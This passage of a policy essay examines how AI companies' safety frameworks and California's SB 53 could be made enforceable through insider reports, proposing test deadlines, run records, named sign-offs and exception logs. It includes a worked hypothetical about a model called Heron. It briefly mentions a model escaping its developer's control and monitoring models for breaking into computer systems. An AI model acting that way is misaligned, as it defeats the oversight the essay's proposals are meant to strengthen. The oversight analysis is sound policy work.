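An insider could therefore have narrowed the dispute considerably but not settled it. Settling it would have required an official willing to adopt an interpretation and defend it in court. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a company releases a model.

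### A breach Anthropic admitted, and how staff can report others

In 2024, Anthropic finished evaluations three days late, a breach that left much less room for dispute. Anyone who knew the deadline and the completion date could establish it without judging whether the lateness was dangerous. Anthropic thought the delay was not dangerous and explained that it had used the extra days to improve the tests.

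The company found the lapse in its first review of how well it had followed the policy, along with two less clear-cut problems. The policy was unclear about how and where Anthropic should record changes to its provisional tests, and the models might have performed slightly better on some evaluations if staff had used standard prompting techniques. An outsider could not easily tell whether either problem was a breach. But poor testing could hide a dangerous capability, so it may be more serious than a three-day delay, even though the delay is easier to prove.

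Under the version of the policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024, employees could also report such problems anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation, investigate their reports, and document any corrective action. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to members of the board.

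OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a possible violation through the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI commits to tracking reports, investigating them "appropriately", and taking proportionate action if it substantiates them. Employees can also request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. This could help them check whether a concern is justified before reporting it. The framework includes no deadline for the investigation and no promise of an answer to the employee, although SB 53 now requires monthly updates for some staff.

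These channels work well for reporting a missed date or a skipped test, which a company may be glad to learn about before a regulator does. They are less useful when an employee disagrees with the company's interpretation of its own framework. In February 2026, an OpenAI employee who shared the Midas Project's reading would have had to challenge a release that had already passed through the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints and can overrule. The employee's best internal option would have been the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can review leadership's decisions, or the full board, which can reverse them.

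## Which codified commitments would make insider reports actionable

OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by stating in advance exactly which models needed misalignment safeguards. Lawyers would call that choosing a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, over a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. With a rule, people can know what the law requires before they act, whereas a court has to work out the details of a standard afterwards.

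### Rules, standards and compulsory plans

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to follow and apply. Under a standard against excessive speed, for example, drivers have to predict what a court will consider excessive, and the court has to decide case by case. A rule is therefore worth the extra cost when it will govern the same conduct thousands of times. AI developers constantly test models, grant staff access and approve releases, so rules may suit these activities. A standard may be better for a model escaping its developer's control, which is rarer and could happen in ways nobody has foreseen.

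The choice also affects what an insider has to prove. A passenger needs only the speedometer reading to report that a driver broke the speed limit, but showing that the speed was excessive also takes evidence about the road, the weather and how careful drivers behave. An AI engineer who alleges that safeguards were inadequate similarly needs evidence of what a careful developer would have done, and may have worked at only one company.

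In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) study laws that require companies to plan how they will prevent harm, without prescribing the method or a measurable result. They find that such laws are most justified where companies differ widely or change their technology quickly, and where officials cannot easily measure the harm. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. Developers' methods change within months, and nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe the way an inspector measures pollution from a chimney.

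SB 53 is a law of this kind because it requires developers to write a framework and comply with it. US food-safety rules for meat and poultry plants take the same approach in more detail. A processor must identify the points in production where it can control a hazard, set a limit for each, decide how often to check it, keep records, and plan what to do if a check fails. Suppose a company chooses to cook its chicken to 74°C. A worker who has a log showing 68°C and proof that the batch left the factory has almost everything an inspector needs. Showing that 74°C is itself too low would be harder, but inspectors can consider that claim too, because they can find a plan inadequate even though it didn't need their approval in advance.

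SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but not to express them as numbers, check them on a schedule or keep a record of every check. An AI engineer may therefore have no record like the temperature log to show an investigator.

### Seven commitments that would help

A legislature could fill these gaps without deciding which safeguards each model needs. The simplest addition is a fixed deadline for evaluations. If a developer had to test every new model for hacking skills within 14 days of finishing its training, an engineer could prove a breach with the training log and the date on the test report. Experts would still have to judge whether the test was good. A deadline can also make a test worse, which is why Anthropic lengthened its own evaluation interval. The law could therefore allow a short extension if the company records the reason before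 the deadline.

Mandatory test records would make the date on that report easier to trust. Each record could identify the model version, the test and its settings, and list every run, including the failures. An employee could then show that a record was missing, or compare a record with the raw output to show that someone had omitted the most worrying run. A missing record would itself be a breach, so a company could not escape a finding by losing it. Experts would still need to interpret the results, because a model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill or may have received poor instructions.

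Test scores do not show everything a model did. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). If the law also required developers to keep the monitoring logs, an employee could point to an alert that nobody had acted on.

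A named sign-off would make one executive responsible for each release or extensive internal use of a model. The executive would sign a statement listing the tests completed, the thresholds the model had crossed and the safeguards in place. An insider could use the release log to show that the model went out before anyone signed, or produce messages showing that the executive had already seen contrary results. Investigators could compare the statement with what the executive knew, but the signature would not prove that the decision was right, and experts might still disagree about whether the safeguards were sufficient.

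Companies will sometimes have good reasons to depart from their own rules. A commitment to log exceptions would require staff to record each departure before it began, with a reason, an end date and the name of the person who approved it. An insider would then need only evidence of the departure and a log with no matching entry to prove a breach. OpenAI's promise to restrict its models' outgoing connections "by default", for example, would become much easier to enforce, because an open connection would be either a recorded exception or a violation. Experts would have to assess the reasons, but anyone could notice if a company made the same exception every week.

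SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework first and publish the change afterward. The law could instead require the developer to send the new text to the authority 30 days before the change takes effect, and to follow the old text until then. An employee with meeting minutes or a manager's instruction could then show that staff had abandoned the old rules early. Experts would still have to judge whether the new text was less safe, and the authority could block it only if the law gave it that power. Changes that clearly strengthen safeguards could take effect at once.

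Developers also need a duty to give the authority accurate information. Under section 50.9 of the NRC's regulations, information that a nuclear plant gives the agency must be complete and accurate in all material respects. The plant must also notify the agency within two working days of identifying information with significant implications for public safety. SB 53's ban on misleading statements does not expressly require a developer to correct an honest statement it later finds was wrong. With such a duty, an engineer could compare a submission with the underlying data and show when managers learned of the error. Experts might have to decide whether the error was large enough to matter.

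The last addition is a corrective notice, which would let the authority respond to a small breach without suing for a penalty. The notice would identify the failure and require the company to fix it by a set date, much as the NRC asks for a written explanation in a Notice of Deviation. Missing that date would be a further breach, which the insider could show with an unchanged access setting or an open repair request. Experts would judge whether a completed repair was good enough.

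The test records and the exceptions log would probably help insiders most, because both make breaches of the other commitments easier to prove. Instead of copying a confidential file, an employee might only need to tell the authority that the record should exist and who keeps it. The authority would then need a right to obtain it quickly. California says it received mostly public information when it subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so the law should require developers to hand over these records on request.

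### One report judged under two clauses

Suppose an invented developer's framework contains this trigger clause:

> When a model shows meaningfully greater cyber capabilities, we will apply appropriate additional safeguards before broad internal use.

The developer finishes training a model called Heron on March 20. On April 1, Heron completes 34 of the 50 simulated attacks in the company's hacking test, compared with 21 for its predecessor. From April 20, about 900 of the company's 6,000 employees use Heron to write software, with its internet connection open. The company blocks the connection on May 4, after staff complain. On May 12, an engineer reports all this to California's Attorney General and includes the test run's ID number.

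An investigator obtains the test output and access logs and confirms every fact in the report. The company replies that most of the 13 extra attacks resulted from better instructions, so Heron is not meaningfully more capable. It adds that use by 15% of its staff is not broad, and that a weekly review of Heron's activity was an appropriate safeguard. Two outside experts disagree about the weekly review, which one considers defensible and the other reckless.

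The Attorney General could still sue, but the case would depend on rival experts, and a judge might think the clause too unclear to justify a penalty. The office would more likely ask the company for an explanation and then close the file. It would have confirmed the facts without establishing a breach, and the company could give Heron's successor to 900 people on the same terms.

Now suppose the company had adopted a clause modelled on the food-safety rules:

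> The head of evaluations will run all 50 simulated attacks on the model within 14 days after its training ends and record every run. Until this testing is done, no more than 40 employees may use the model and its internet connection stays blocked. The same limits apply afterward if the model completes 30 or more attacks in any run. Only the chief safety officer may lift these limits, by signing a release statement. Staff must log any exception before it begins.

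The company met the deadline by running the test 12 days after training ended. But Heron scored 34, and the access logs show 900 users and an open connection. The investigator finds no signed release statement and no entry in the exceptions log. The company therefore breached its framework from April 20, and the connection stayed open for 14 days.

The argument about better instructions no longer helps the company, because the clause depends on the score, whatever the reason for it. Repeating the test and scoring 27 would not help either, since the clause covers "any run". The company could argue that a technical fault had invalidated the first result, but it would have to explain why nobody had logged an exception on that ground before giving Heron to 900 people.

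The Attorney General could now seek a penalty under SB 53 without first winning an argument about what "meaningfully" means. If the law also provided for corrective notices, the office could order the company to restore the limits within two days, search the logs for any harm Heron did while online, and report the results within two weeks. The engineer could see whether the company restored the limits.

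Experts might still doubt that 30 attacks is the right limit, or that the test measures real danger. Their assessment of the harm Heron could have done would affect the size of the penalty. But the authority could require a correction before they agreed on any of this.

The rewritten clause also has a gap. If Heron had completed only 29 attacks, the company could have given it to everyone, even if those 29 included the most dangerous ones. Under the original clause, the engineer could at least have argued that Heron was meaningfully more capable. The company could close this gap by keeping the old sentence as an additional trigger. That sentence would be as hard to enforce as before, but the company could no longer use its vagueness to justify giving everyone a model that completed 34 attacks.

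### OpenAI's agreement with California

California already has an agreement with OpenAI that addresses who makes safety decisions. In October 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, in return for commitments set out in a memorandum of understanding. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release.

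An insider with board minutes might be able to show that directors had weighed lost revenue before approving a model, or that managers had gone ahead after the committee told them to stop. Either would be strong evidence. But the agreement does not specify a test result that obliges the committee to stop a release. If an employee thought the committee had been too lenient, the authority would have to judge the decision itself, which leaves much room for disagreement.

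The agreement is similar to the commitments a nuclear company negotiates with the NRC, though Bonta obtained it through his power to supervise charities. He has no such power over most other AI developers, so getting similar promises from them would require a general law.

### SB 813 and California's November recommendations

California has begun to build institutions that could interpret safety requirements. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026, provides for a commission to write standards for AI auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyzes the bill as it stood in July. Under that version, the commission would publish minimum standards for checking whether an AI system complies with state law, and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum. Specially qualified auditors called independent verification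 organizations would assess systems against the advanced standards.

In that version, failing to meet one of these standards would not by itself make a company liable, so an engineer's report that a model had failed an advanced standard might be true but not actionable. The minimum standards could be more useful. If the commission published criteria for complying with SB 53, an investigator could compare the company's interpretation of the law with an outside one. Late amendments also defined the minimum standards partly by a company's internal controls, which employees are well placed to observe.

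The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill did not make clear whether the standards were advice, unofficial benchmarks or conditions for complying with other laws. This criticism is also fair from an insider's point of view, because an employee deciding whether to report a missed standard would want to know whether the state could act on it. The Chamber also doubted that seven commissioners could have enough expertise to cover every use of AI, though the bill would have them consult working groups.

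In November 2026 the state proposed going further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations under which the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would need verified procedures for shutting their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

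Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists further proposals to extend the state's AI whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, and to cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The state would also license auditors, and might assign them to developers so that companies could not choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories.

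The baseline standards would matter most to an insider program, because a developer could not delete them from its framework. Their value would depend on their wording. A state standard requiring "appropriate" safeguards would leave the Attorney General with the same problem that the company's original clause about Heron did. Whistleblower protection for contractors would help the program get evidence, since outside testers often see the raw results.

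The proposed shutdown power is for companies that refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. Officials would rightly hesitate to use it over a missing signature or a late test. Neither the governor's announcement nor Lost Coast Outpost's list mentions a smaller corrective notice, an exceptions log or advance notice of framework changes. Legislators could add these measures to a bill when they return to Sacramento on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

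A federal proposal would do more to connect an auditor's findings with enforcement. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Assembly committee reports that the draft would require large developers to have a licensed verification organization check their compliance twice a year. Unlike the Illinois auditors, the organization would also assess whether the developer's framework was adequate. A federal center would receive the results and could refer matters to the Attorney General or another agency. This would give engineers a place to report limits they thought were too weak, as well as limits that had been ignored.

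### Dario Amodei's proposals

Some developers have asked for binding duties too. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that frontier developers test their models for catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced those risks, publish their findings, and answer to an agency with authority to act on the results. In November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of progress.

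*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a proposed risk assessment that a company would have to complete whenever it began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally. Because this trigger is clear, an engineer could report that training had begun and no assessment existed. The embedded evaluators, who would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices, could corroborate an insider's report, or find the problem themselves if employees were afraid to speak.

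Amodei would also let the government block releases and internal deployments that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Applying that standard would require expert judgment, but he wants officials to follow a defined administrative process so that their decisions are not arbitrary or secret. Insiders could submit evidence in that process before a model is released, whereas a suit for a penalty usually comes afterwards.

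Anthropic has voluntarily committed to waiting 14 days after training each model before letting the model do research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. An employee could check this by comparing the date training finished with the log of the model's research tasks. People could still disagree about which tasks count, since a model that fixes a fault in testing software may indirectly speed up capabilities research. Experts would also have to decide whether 14 days is long enough to find a dangerous flaw.

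Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. It said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay may have done more for safety than the 14-day wait, but no commitment required it, so if the company had gone ahead in November, an employee would have had no broken promise to report.

### Whether exact rules age too quickly

Amodei used to be more wary of binding rules. He has explained that it was unclear in 2023 and 2024 what form AI's risks would take and how best to test for them. Laws written then might have created pointless paperwork while missing the most important dangers. Anthropic decided that developers should first have to disclose what they were doing.

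Ziosi and colleagues make a similar case for flexibility in their Carnegie Endowment report. They write that acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They regard SB 53's mix of trust and verification as a first step that will supply evidence for later laws, and they want California to ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

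This argument is persuasive when applied to numerical limits on AI capabilities. A limit of 60% on OpenAI's simulated network attacks would have separated GPT-5.3-Codex from its predecessor, but it may be of little use to investigators assessing later models if they all score above 90%. A legislature that had put that limit and that test into a statute would soon have had to amend it.

The argument is much less persuasive when applied to commitments about dates, records, signatures and exceptions. A duty to record every run of a test, for example, does not depend on which test is best this year. These commitments would also produce the evidence that Ziosi and colleagues want. The law could sensibly require each developer to set a number in its trigger clause and keep the records, while letting the developer choose that number and revise it with advance notice.

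Another way to cope with change is to read commitments in light of their purpose. The EU's code of practice for AI models calls for this because the technology moves so quickly, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. This makes it harder for a developer to exploit an outdated definition, but the investigator then has to argue about a commitment's purpose, which can't be established from an engineer's log.

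### Whether companies would tick boxes or promise less

With exact rules alone, a company could still keep perfect records of useless tests, and staff judged on deadlines may finish on time instead of pursuing a strange result. An authority that closed every case once the dates matched would miss the reports that most need its attention.

Compulsory planning can still change what companies do. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of their planned projects. The figure is self-reported, and "at least some" could mean one minor change. AI companies would probably need more outside pressure than these factories did, because cutting waste can save a factory money, while delaying a powerful model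 usually costs its developer money.

The cost of compliance could also protect large companies from competition. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the monitoring OpenAI wants California to require could create a regulatory "moat" if it eventually applied to smaller developers. OpenAI said its stronger safeguards had required substantial engineering and delayed its research. But SB 53's framework duty applies only to large developers. Dated test records and an exceptions log are far cheaper than monitoring every training run, so a legislature could extend those requirements to smaller companies first.

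The most serious objection is that developers will respond to enforceable promises by making fewer of them. Coglianese and Lazer explain the incentive with an example. Suppose a company thinks a planning exercise has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save it $1 million. The expected benefit is $100,000, so the exercise is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that it will reveal a safety measure costing $2 million, which the regulator would force the company to adopt. That adds an expected cost of $200,000, so the exercise has an expected value of minus $100,000 before the company has paid for it, and a company free to choose would not do it.

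Even a company that did plan would have a reason to hide costly findings from the regulator. Similarly, an AI developer could avoid testing a model's hacking ability if a high score would oblige it to keep a valuable model from its staff. SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework, but it doesn't require the framework to include any numbers.

Corrective notices, which order a company to fix a breach, would reduce this problem a little. If a small breach usually led only to a notice when the company fixed it promptly, an honest company would have less to fear from making an exact promise. The authority could keep fines for concealment, repeated breaches and failures to obey a notice. If the authority were too lenient, though, a developer might decide that breaking its promise was cheaper than delaying a model.

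Legal minimums would do more to make insider reports actionable. The law could require every large developer to run a hacking test by a fixed date, state in advance which score would trigger safeguards, and record the result. As in food safety, the company could choose that score and officials could challenge one that was too lax. Replacing "30 or more attacks" with "meaningfully greater cyber capabilities" would then itself break the law, and an engineer could report the change before anyone used the model.
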